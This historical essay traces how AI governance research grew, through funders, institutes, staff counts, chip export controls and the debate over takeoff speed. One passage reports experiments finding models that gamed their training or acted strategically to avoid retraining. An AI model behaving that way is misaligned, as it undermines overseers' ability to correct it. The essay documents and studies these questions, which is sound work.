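GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave governance researchers something concrete to study. Before 2019, researchers writing about whether developers should withhold dangerous systems had to imagine the system. Afterwards, they could examine an actual decision and the reason given for it, and disagree about whether OpenAI had been prudent or had exaggerated the danger. In 2021, CSET researchers published tests of how well GPT-3 could write disinformation. Specialists could also see that GPT-3 was part of a wider trend. The AI Index for 2021 noted that Google and Microsoft had added a language model called BERT to their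 search engines, and that systems had quickly matched human performance on SuperGLUE, a test researchers had built because the previous one had become too easy for models.

The language models came too late to explain the founding of GovAI or the grant for CSET. They might explain why Open Philanthropy made many more grants in 2020 than in 2019, but none of the large 2020 grants funded work on language models.

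AI progress before GPT-2 is a more plausible cause. In 2015 and 2016, funders could see that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved image recognition and game-playing. Open Philanthropy cited those advances in its 2016 reasoning. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates the foundation's first work on AI safety to 2015, when few philanthropists were involved and the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, was two years away.

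### Institutions founded for other reasons

One way to test whether the field would have grown anyway is to look at organisations whose founders were not worried about takeoff. If they appeared at about the same time as the others, and with similar funding, belief in takeoff looks less necessary to explain the growth.

| Body | Start | Money or backing | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | January 2017 | $27 million from foundations and individual donors | AI in the public interest |
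| AI Now Institute, New York University | November 2017 | The university and private donors | Bias, labour, surveillance and civil rights |
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | June 2018 | European Commission; 52 appointed experts | Trustworthy AI |
| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | March 2019 | Fundraising goal of $1 billion | AI research with attention to its effects on people |
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | 42 governments | Shared standards for trustworthy AI |

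AI Now and the European expert group on AI did not need a takeoff argument for their work. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now to study harm that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance. The European group's guidelines mentioned superintelligence and transformative AI only in passing, with the remark that many people thought such concerns unrealistic. The European Commission drew on the group's work when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

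The money was comparable too. The $27 million initiative, funded mainly by the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, was nearly four times as large as all the grants outside CSET that Open Philanthropy made mainly for governance by the end of 2020. That comparison excludes the governance share of mixed grants, such as the one to OpenAI. Stanford's goal was about sixteen times Open Philanthropy's total including CSET, but it was not a budget, and most of the money was for AI research of every kind.

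Companies and governments also published many statements of principle. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) cites 117 documents on AI principles from 2015 to 2020, collected by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston. Forty-five appeared in the busiest year and two in each of the two quietest. Private companies wrote more than any other kind of organisation, and 2018 was the peak for technology companies such as IBM, Google and Facebook and for several British, European and Australian government agencies. Common themes were privacy, accountability, transparency and explainability. Critics objected that most of the documents were vague and not binding, so the count is better evidence that organisations wanted to be seen to care about AI governance than that they were doing much of it.

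The comparison group is less distinct than it looks in the table, because people with different reasons for caring about AI read one another's work and served on the same committees. Jaan Tallinn, who helped fund GovAI, sat on the EU expert group. Hoffman was one of OpenAI's original backers. Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director, co-directed the AI Index that Stanford's institute published, and Muehlhauser listed Clark's newsletter among the governance work he had found helpful.

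### The Leverhulme Centre as a mixed case

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, fits neither group. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects, gave it £10 million over ten years. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the award in December 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The grant was ten times what the Oxford-Cambridge centre had received that July.

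The people who proposed the new Cambridge centre were worried about superintelligence. They developed the proposal at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*). Bostrom led the Oxford branch, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thought that human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history, led the one at Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the centre would have a broader remit than catastrophic risk and superintelligence, including nearer-term problems such as lethal autonomous weapons. The announcement mentioned the possibility that machines might exceed human intelligence later this century, but included no claim about how quickly they would do so.

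The trust had asked only for "bold, disruptive thinking", without naming a subject. So a funder with no known interest in takeoff paid for a centre designed by people concerned about superintelligence. This suggests that money was available for the subject without a sympathetic donor, but that somebody had to propose it, and in 2015 the people who did were those worried about advanced AI. About ten new postdoctoral positions followed, with ten years of funding, which Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped would let talented people make lasting careers in the field.

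### Counting publications

The most useful yearly count comes from Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics*. They searched Google Scholar for articles and books whose titles contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with "ethics" or "ethical". The table shows their figures alongside Open Philanthropy's grants mainly for governance, excluding CSET.

| Year | Titles on AI ethics | Open Philanthropy's governance grants, without CSET |
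|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | $0 |
| 2016 | 21 | $0.3 million |
| 2017 | 45 | $2.1 million |
| 2018 | 128 | $1.2 million |
| 2019 | 334 | $0 |
| 2020 | 342 (part of the year) | $3.4 million |

The number of titles roughly doubled each year until 2017 and then grew faster. From 2016 to 2020 it grew about sixteenfold, while the foundation's grants outside CSET grew about elevenfold, so by this rough measure its spending did not outpace general interest in the subject. But the two did not move together from year to year. In 2019, the number of titles rose by more than 200, while the foundation made no grants of this kind outside CSET.

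The count leaves out policy and governance papers that don't mention ethics in the title, such as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. This makes it more useful as a comparison, because GovAI's best-known reports cannot inflate the figure. It measures the growth of a neighbouring field in which, judging by the titles, takeoff was not the main subject.

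Some of the rise reflects the growth of AI research. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that publication sped up after 2015 in all five subfields it covers, probably because of deep learning and larger datasets. The AI Index counted 5,478 AI papers on a large preprint site in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, just over six times as many. If titles on AI ethics had grown at that rate, there would have been about 63 in 2020. Borenstein and colleagues found 342 before the year was over, so most of the increase came from growing interest in ethics rather than from the growth of AI research.

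Other counts also show growth but disagree about how much. Benefo, Tingler, White and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical, legal, social, and economic (ELSE) implications of artificial intelligence*, examined 1,028 publications from 1991 to 2020 and found that the subject had gained momentum in the last five years. *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2022) reports a far smaller rise, from 453 papers in 2000–2009 to 720 in 2010–2019. The Google Scholar figures for the same two decades total 30 and 572. The worldwide analysis seems to include papers on other subjects, since its most cited paper appeared in a surgery journal and the publication that appears most often in it is a robotics magazine.

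Keyword searches are unreliable even when researchers choose the words carefully. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of papers at leading AI conferences and journals. The AI Index used their method and found that matching titles more than doubled after 2015, though the average number of matches per paper stayed low. But the word list includes "secure", "security" and "fooling", which also appear in purely technical work on tricking image classifiers. CSET found that about 14% of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 contained a word associated with trustworthy AI, and warned that many of them were not about trustworthy AI. Some that used "reliability", for example, were about using AI to make other machines more reliable.

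Technical safety research also grew. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, the yearly number of such articles with American authors rose by 181% between 2017 and 2022, and the number with British authors by 227%. The most productive organisations were Carnegie Mellon University, Google and Stanford, none of which was founded because of beliefs about takeoff.

### The questions that other centres left alone

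If Muehlhauser was right in 2020 that few people in AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI, most of the field had grown without that focus. He also listed governance work that he thought had probably helped, regardless of whether concern about transformative AI had motivated it or the foundation had paid for it. The list includes papers on deep learning's reliability and on managing competition between countries, as well as data on the AI workforce from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy.

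Muehlhauser's remark is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because he called it the foundation's "sense" and gave no count. The foundation also defined AI governance so broadly that the field included nearly everyone who was writing AI principles or arguing about facial recognition, and it would be surprising if many of them had been thinking about transformative AI. The remark describes the field in 2020, when it was much larger than the few organisations, mostly linked to effective altruism, that Karnofsky had found in 2016. The early entrants may have believed in takeoff while most of the later ones did not, in which case general growth explains the size of the field in 2020 better than it explains the presence of those first organisations.

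General growth explains the choice of questions less well. GovAI produced the Windfall Clause and studied the deployment problem and the failure of nuclear control after 1945, while AI Now and the EU expert group did no similar work. More requests for advice from officials in 2018 would not have produced this research, because hardly any officials were asking about these topics.

The difference between GovAI and AI Now was one of degree, though. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe's slides for a talk on GovAI's programme, lists twenty political challenges from near-term AI, including privacy, fairness, tax law, competition policy, inequality and autonomous weapons. AI Now could have worked on most of them. GovAI also worked on transformative AI, which was a minority of its output but a large part of its founders' reason for starting it.

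The same slides describe how the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed in 1939 about how to act on uncertain evidence. Both thought a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and Fermi put the chance at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Similarly, thousands of researchers and officials saw AlphaGo win in 2016, and most of them didn't start planning for transformative AI. Visible progress can explain why so many people became interested in AI, but planning for AI that did not yet exist also required a belief that it might come soon and a willingness to act on a small probability. Open Philanthropy had both, and neither is a belief about the speed of takeoff.

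The comparison can show that research on the social effects of AI would have grown without anyone worrying about takeoff, because it grew at institutions where nobody gave that reason. It can't show how much of GovAI's or CSET's growth came from beliefs about takeoff and how much from visible progress in AI, since the two affected each other. AlphaGo, for example, may have drawn Dafoe to the subject by changing his beliefs. A statistical estimate isn't possible either, because there are only a handful of institutions, with overlapping people and very different budgets.

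CSET is easier than GovAI to imagine without people who believed in takeoff. By 2018 there was a congressional commission, a Chinese plan to respond to and a group of former officials who understood AI. Another foundation could have decided to fund a think tank in Washington, though perhaps a smaller and later one. It is harder to think of another funder that would have paid five researchers in 2018 to work on the long-term questions in GovAI's agenda. The Leverhulme Trust is the best candidate, but it had acted on a proposal from people who already shared GovAI's concerns.

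## The case that ChatGPT made the turn

Staff growth after 2022 supports the view that ChatGPT was the turning point for AI governance research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post that estimates staff organisation by organisation, found that about 100 people worked on the policy, governance and advocacy side of AI safety in 2022, and about 500 in 2025. Beliefs about advanced AI or rivalry with China may have led to the founding of CSET and GovAI, but most of the people who now do this work joined after November 2022.

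### How small the field was in 2021

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser wrote that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good AI governance grants to spend as fast as it wanted. Few people shared the foundation's concern for the very long run. He guessed that a few thousand did, since there were about 6,500 active effective altruists and 40% of those surveyed put the long-term future first, which gives 2,600. Fewer still had the skills or interest to work on AI governance.

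The foundation could also fund people who had never heard of longtermism, as most of its governance grants did. But to choose among their projects, it needed to know which goals were worth pursuing. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer. He suspected they agreed less than they had a few years before. With so little agreement, the field would have struggled to tell a government what to regulate.

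### Before and after in numbers

GovAI is the easiest of the early institutions to follow past 2022 because it publishes yearly figures. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 a year earlier, and six more were due to join in January, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The table compares GovAI's figures with those for the field. Its counts of new organisations are based on the founding years listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

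| Measure | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in non-technical AI safety work | about 100 (2022) | about 500 (2025) | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| People in technical AI safety work | about 300 (2022) | about 600 (2025) | same |
| New governance and advocacy organisations | 6 (2021–2022) | 18 (2023–2024) | same |
| New technical safety groups | 23 (2021–2022) | 25 (2023–2024) | same |
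| GovAI's team | 10 (2021) | 40 (end of 2025) | GovAI |
| GovAI's fellows | 7 (2020) | 81 (2025) | GovAI |
| Applications for GovAI's fellowships | more than 250 (2019) | 18,000 (2025) | GovAI |

The founding years are the best evidence in the table that ChatGPT caused the turn. Three times as many governance and advocacy organisations started in 2023 and 2024 as in 2021 and 2022. New technical groups appeared at almost the same pace in both periods, because technical research had already taken off in 2021, when Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center all started. If a general rise of interest in AI safety explained everything, both kinds of work should have sped up together. The list of governance organisations probably leaves out some that closed, which would make the earlier years look emptier than they were, but it would have to miss about a dozen from 2021 and 2022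 to close the gap.

Governments account for much of the difference. The organisations founded since 2023 employ 195 of the people on the non-technical list, and 85 of those work for the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute or the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of the three existed in 2021.

The staff numbers are rough guesses from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. CSET, for example, appears with 20 people although it had more than 50 full-time staff by 2022. The analysis also found that a straight line fits the growth of the non-technical field since 2010 well, which would be evidence against a sudden break. But its model counts each organisation at its present staff size from the year it was founded, so GovAI appears with 40 people in 2018, when it had five researchers. This exaggerates the early years and would hide a jump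 if there was one.

GovAI's record shows less of a change than the table suggests. Its research staff grew by about 34% a year from 2018 to 2020. From its relaunch in 2021 to the end of 2025, it grew from 10 people to 40, or about 41% a year. The two counts are not fully comparable because the later one includes visiting staff and a larger operations team. Still, GovAI was growing at nearly the same rate before ChatGPT, though it added two people a year then and seven or eight a year afterward. Small institutes often stop growing once they have exhausted their first donors and their founders' circle of friends, so the demand that followed ChatGPT may have mattered mainly because it let GovAI keep growing.

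Fellowship applications did jump after ChatGPT, but mostly in 2024 or later. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 670 applications for its fellowship in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, and 9,700 in 2024. It also says that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in three years, which implies fewer than 100 in 2021. GPT-3, which specialists had been able to see since 2020, evidently did not lead many people to apply. The Institute for Law & AI's fellowship drew 9.5 times as many applications in 2025 as in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and the institute's core team grew from 20 to 28. Some of the increase in applications may only show that chatbots had made them easier to write.

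Funding also grew after ChatGPT. In May 2023 Good Ventures recorded a $3 million grant to GovAI, about as much as Open Philanthropy had given it in total up to July 2022. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double its 2024 spending. That was also more than the $7 million Open Philanthropy had given in total up to 2020 in grants mainly for governance, excluding those to CSET.

The foundation's yearly totals for governance since 2022 are harder to establish, because Coefficient Giving's 2025 retrospective gives none. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that his colleagues regularly advised more than twenty other philanthropists, and that over the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to groups working on global catastrophic risks. That sum includes money for work on pandemics as well as AI.

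### From fear of early regulation to support for some of it

The aims changed as well as the numbers. In 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy had been unsure whether regulating AI would help or harm. It therefore funded many people who disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, according to Coefficient Giving's retrospective.

By 2025 the foundation thought governments had many policy levers that they "can and should use right now". Its list of valuable work, not all of which it had funded, included California's SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. Both would make large developers adopt certain safety and security practices. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that AI companies needed substantial regulatory guardrails, and that organisations his team supported regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading companies seemed to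 oppose.

The foundation now thought it could tell helpful rules from harmful ones in a few cases, all involving the most dangerous systems. It still did not support regulation in general. It wrote that rules aimed at smaller harms often seemed too restrictive, and that it was usually sceptical of any rule that would do little about the worst cases.

ChatGPT may have had little to do with that change of mind. Coefficient Giving's explanation is that AI systems improved quickly, the heads of the leading companies and several prominent researchers came to agree that the worst cases deserved attention, and experiments began to find models that gamed their training or behaved strategically to avoid being retrained. All of this could have happened if language models had remained tools for programmers, although the companies would have had less money and their leaders less reason to speak in public.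 Coefficient Giving mentions the release of ChatGPT as a turning point only for geopolitics, writing that governments have since begun to prioritise AI competitiveness and access to semiconductors. This shift began earlier. China published its plan for AI in 2017, and the United States restricted the sale of AI chips to China in October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release.

The change after ChatGPT is clearer in GovAI's work. In 2018 GovAI did not yet have robust recommendations for governments. In 2025 Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Other staff advised companies on their safety frameworks, which define the level of danger at which a company should hold back a system. GovAI's report on 2023 describes the audience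 that made this work possible. Governments and companies "now feel pressure to act", GovAI wrote, but they did not know what to do, concrete proposals were scarce, and they could not hire enough experts.

CSET moved in the same direction. Its *2025 Annual Report* highlights an argument against stopping American states from regulating AI, on the grounds that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" by doing so and that both innovation and national security need governance.

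Public advocacy was rarer still before 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists nine organisations whose main work is advocacy. Two date from before 2022, one from 2022 and six from 2023 or later. One of those six, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had done technical research since 2000, but the analysis closes its technical entry in 2024 and opens a new one under advocacy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the training of the most powerful systems, and that November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

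### Where the early staff had gone by November 2022

The counterargument is that the people who mattered most were already in place before ChatGPT. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, held several senior posts in President Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help write the administration's AI policy, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. Matheny then became head of RAND, a much larger research organisation with long ties to the military.

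Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021 while still working at CSET, and she was a director when the company released ChatGPT. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He was back within days, and she left the board. By the end of 2025 she was CSET's interim executive director and sat on GovAI's board with Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to remove Altman.

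Allan Dafoe went to DeepMind because he thought he would have more influence inside. In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, he said that he had been informally advising two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and that he could advise them better if he understood the decisions they faced. He also argued from history that a great deal in a crisis depends on which people are present and what ideas they have brought.

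| Person | Early post | Post when ChatGPT came out | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director, CSET | Head of RAND | Still head of RAND in 2026 |
| Ben Buchanan | Head of cyber and AI research, CSET | White House | Professor at Georgetown |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy, CSET | CSET, and OpenAI's board | Interim director, CSET |
| Allan Dafoe | Director, GovAI | DeepMind | Director of frontier safety and governance, Google DeepMind |
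| Jade Leung | Researcher, GovAI | OpenAI | Technology chief of Britain's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser |

These careers are good evidence that the field had influence before the public had heard of language models, but weaker evidence that CSET and GovAI created that influence. Matheny had run a government research agency and Buchanan was already a professor who wrote about cybersecurity, so either might have reached the White House without CSET. CSET gathered such people two years before a new administration began hiring and gave them time to work on AI. GovAI's contribution is clearer, because Leung was a doctoral student when she worked there, and few other places in 2018 would have trained her in the subject.

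The field was also small. A few people in influential positions can shape a policy, but they could not have staffed the offices that governments opened in 2023 and 2024.

### The chip controls of October 2022

If the early institutions had real influence before ChatGPT, it should be visible in the export controls of 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The controls were probably the most consequential AI policy adopted by any Western government up to then, and AI was one of their main targets.

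By 2021, CSET had already published detailed studies of the semiconductor supply chain and of policies to secure it, which Muehlhauser counted among the most informative research of the previous six years. The studies described how few countries make the machines that advanced chip factories depend on, and their main writer, Saif Khan, recommended that the United States and its allies control exports of those machines. He later worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. The rule's design matches his argument, since it covers chipmaking tools as well as finished chips.

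Buchanan's role also points to CSET. The news site Semafor, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, called him "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's attempt to restrict chip exports. That attempt produced several rules and lasted until January 2025, so the description doesn't show how much of the first rule was his work. The Examiner adds that the Trump administration eventually rescinded the rule restricting chip exports, but the rule it rescinded in 2025 was a later one, from the last days of Biden's term. Matheny had left the White House about four months before the October controls came out.

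Earlier events weaken the case for CSET's influence. In 2019 and 2020 the Trump administration cut off the Chinese company Huawei from much of the world's chip supply and pressed the Dutch government to stop China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. CSET's main reports on chips came out in January 2021. American officials therefore already wanted to use chips against Chinese rivals, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence or a think tank's work. CSET's research probably had more effect on how officials drew up the October rule, and on their choice of AI chips as a target, than on the decision to restrict China. No public evidence links a particular clause to a CSET report, so even this is partly a guess based on the timing and the people involved.

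Open Philanthropy's case for CSET had relied on Richard Danzig's warning that officials pay too much attention to staying ahead of rivals. Three years later, former CSET staff were helping to run a policy meant to keep China behind, an outcome Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have planned. By 2025 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had changed its tone too, writing that it was very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries.

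The controls do show that ChatGPT did not create government demand for expertise on AI, because national security officials wanted it before November 2022. County commissioners, most legislators and most heads of government did not want it then.

### Politico's investigation and its successors

In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It argued that this network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, and that this focus might crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the findings in Fortune a few days later, went further and called the influence covert.

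Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at GovAI and CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy. The idea was older than ChatGPT, since Open Philanthropy had run its own technology policy fellowship in 2021, open to people who knew little about policymaking.

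The criticism shifted from a centre-left worry that talk of AI doom would draw attention away from present harms to a conservative worry about conflicts of interest. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to federal agencies that fellows hired under the personnel law might be shaping policy to suit "their organizations' funders and not the American people". He named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who, with his wife Cari Tuna, provides most of the foundation's money. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake, then reportedly worth $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The Examiner returned to the matter in April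 2026 with documents about Buchanan's hiring.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed every legal and ethics rule, answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Buchanan's case also differs from that of the fellows Politico described because the government reimbursed his salary, so the foundation did not pay for his time there.

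In late 2024, Muehlhauser answered some of the broader charges, writing that the foundation's AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies and instead funded many organisations that disagreed with one another. As an example, Coefficient Giving cites two groups it had supported. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop dangerous pathogens, while a RAND paper from the other found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack.

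This answers the charge that the foundation buys conclusions, but it answers Politico's complaint, which was about attention, less well. Two groups that disagree about whether chatbots help bioterrorists are both working on bioterrorism, and neither has time to study biased hiring software. The Examiner concedes that donors often back people who already agree with them, but points out that this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy discussions. That seems right, and it would be true even if nobody took instructions.

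With export controls, it is harder to claim that the network served AI companies. Altman and others argued that American companies were not short of advanced chips, while Anthropic wanted the controls kept. Because the leading companies disagreed, the controls were not simply the industry's policy, though they could still suit one company.

Politico and the Examiner disagree with GovAI about nearly everything else, but the critics' claim that a network "took over Washington" within eleven months of ChatGPT also implies that somebody had been building it for years.

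### Did belief build the supply and ChatGPT the demand?

One possible compromise is that people who believed advanced AI might come soon trained experts before there was a market for them, and then ChatGPT created the market. GovAI tells its history this way. Ben Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's 2025 report that the institute was founded on a "speculative" premise, when the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys", meaning systems like AlphaGo that had little practical use. He argues that the premise is no longer speculative, because AI is now changing how people work and learn.

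The compromise is right about what the early funders intended. In 2021 Muehlhauser advised people concerned about the long run to prepare for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which people might make the decisions that matter most. If it came before 2100, he thought it most likely to begin between 2025 and 2060. Because nobody yet knew which policies to pursue, he suggested spending years earning credibility in government or industry and using it once somebody did. Matheny's, Toner's and Leung's careers fit that advice well.

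The compromise goes too far on the number of people. If all of the roughly 100 people who did non-technical work in 2022 were still doing it in 2025, they would make up a fifth of that year's 500, so at least four-fifths of the present workforce arrived later. Belief about advanced AI brought in some of the senior people, while ChatGPT brought in most of the rest and created the demand for them. Many newcomers presumably share the early field's beliefs, but they acquired them, or at least acted on them, after ChatGPT came out.

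The early institutions also absorbed the newcomers. GovAI hosted 81 fellows in 2025 by one count in its report and 74 by another, fewer than one in 200 applicants in either case. It could not have hosted that many without experienced researchers to supervise them. About 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. A new institute in 2023 would have been where GovAI was in 2018, with a few researchers and no reputation, and GovAI took seven years to grow from that to 40 people. More money would have shortened that, but probably not to one or two years, since Muehlhauser had found in 2021 that money was not what the field lacked.

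If GovAI and CSET had never existed, governments would have found other experts. AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the scholars who had advised the European Commission were all at work before ChatGPT. They would have said more about bias, workers and surveillance, and less about pathogens and the loss of control over machines. Politico complained that Washington had heard too much about these last two dangers. The early believers may therefore have affected what governments worried about when they turned to AI more than whether they turned to it at all.

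## Whether beliefs about takeoff speed changed before the field grew

Belief in a gradual takeoff could have caused AI governance research to grow only if the people who founded and funded the field held that belief first. The best-known arguments for gradual takeoff from within AI safety were published in February 2018, after GovAI's predecessors began in 2015 and 2016 but eleven months before the first CSET grant. This timing is evidence against the explanation for GovAI, unless private opinion had changed earlier, but it remains a possible explanation for CSET.

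### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then one of very few groups worried about AI safety. He expected an AI to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. He argued that the human brain, which evolution had built, could not redesign itself, but an AI that was good enough at programming could rewrite its own code, including the code it used to do the rewriting. He thought one project could go through this process on its own.

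Hanson replied that progress comes from many small improvements that others copy or buy, much the same argument he later made to Open Philanthropy. He doubted that a single project could leave the rest of the world behind.

A serious case against a sudden, private takeoff was therefore public seven years before the first governance grant. If that case drove the field's growth, we would expect the number of people who accepted it to have risen first.

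In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. He could not rule out a slow takeoff, because nobody knew how hard it would be to improve a human-level system's software or give it more hardware. His moderate takeoff could last for years, so the range he favoured includes some of what people later called gradual takeoff.

About a month after the 2015 centre won its grant, its co-funder, Open Philanthropy, had no settled view on takeoff speed. Its 2015 review of the risks called it "highly uncertain" how quickly AI would go from subhuman to superhuman intelligence. The review's example was chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating every human. That example is weaker than it looks, because human programmers improved the chess programs, while Bostrom's fast takeoff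 depends on AI doing that work itself. The review also said that progress could be surprisingly rapid and leave society unprepared.

### February 2018

AI Impacts published its review of the arguments for a sudden jump on 23 February 2018, and Christiano's essay followed the next day. Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. She wanted a written summary because so much of the debate had gone on in private conversations.

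In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. If a program's score had been rising by 10 points a year and one advance added 100, the jump would be worth ten years. AI Impacts found a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a little over five years. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare in any technology. The group had verified about five and knew of several other likely ones, though it had not finished looking.

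It then asked whether AI was likely to be an exception, and it found answers to the usual arguments:

- Humans do far better than chimpanzees with brains that are not very different, which suggests that a small gain in intelligence can have huge effects. But evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, such as science, while AI developers will aim at them directly.
- AI that improves AI would create a feedback loop. Feedback loops are common, though, and very few have run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world.
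- Once one advanced system exists, its developers can make many copies cheaply. The same is true of an audio player, and a new audio player causes no upheaval, because people already have copies of a slightly worse one.
- Intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm that somebody will suddenly find. People have invented many simple things before, and large jumps were still rare.

The reply about copies is the most persuasive, since it applies to nearly all software. But it assumes that a slightly worse AI will already be in wide use, which believers in fast takeoff dispute. The reply about feedback loops is less convincing. Most past feedback loops depended on people, who need about twenty years to grow up and train, and an AI that does research would not need that time.

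AI Impacts said it knew of no compelling reason to expect a large jump, but called the question open because many who had thought about it disagreed. It last revised the page in May 2020, so some of the wording may date from after 2018.

The review allows for a takeoff that is both smooth and fast, since the group acknowledged that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay based on discussions on LessWrong, also distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuous one.

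The most useful evidence for when opinion changed is what Christiano and Grace wrote about other people's views. Christiano wrote that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him. Grace thought that many who had considered the matter gave substantial probability to a "local takeoff", in which a small group or a single AI pulls away from the rest of the world. She was disappointed by how rarely the debate had changed anyone's mind. Writers who challenge a common view can exaggerate how common it is, but both knew the people concerned. If they were right, most of the field had not accepted gradual takeoff by early 2018, when the Yale group was already two years old.

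### Doubts from inside the field, 2018 to 2021

Ben Garfinkel was among the first at GovAI to question the older arguments in public. He gave a talk in London in 2018 called *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?* In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separated two claims about speed that people had tended to treat as one. "Sudden emergence" is the claim that AI with human-like breadth will appear abruptly, in a world that weaker systems have hardly changed. "Explosive aftermath" is the claim that progress will speed up enormously once such AI exists. Either could be true without the other, and Garfinkel thought sudden emergence was less likely. If AI emerged gradually instead, people would have more time to notice the risks and deal with them.

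Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who later worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, found a similar muddle in the arguments for AI safety. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (January 2019), he listed six separate arguments, starting with the one from *Superintelligence*. Others concerned misuse, the difficulty of training systems to do what people want, and the large effects AI would have. The length of the list did not reassure him, and he wrote that it is a warning sign of motivated reasoning when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons.

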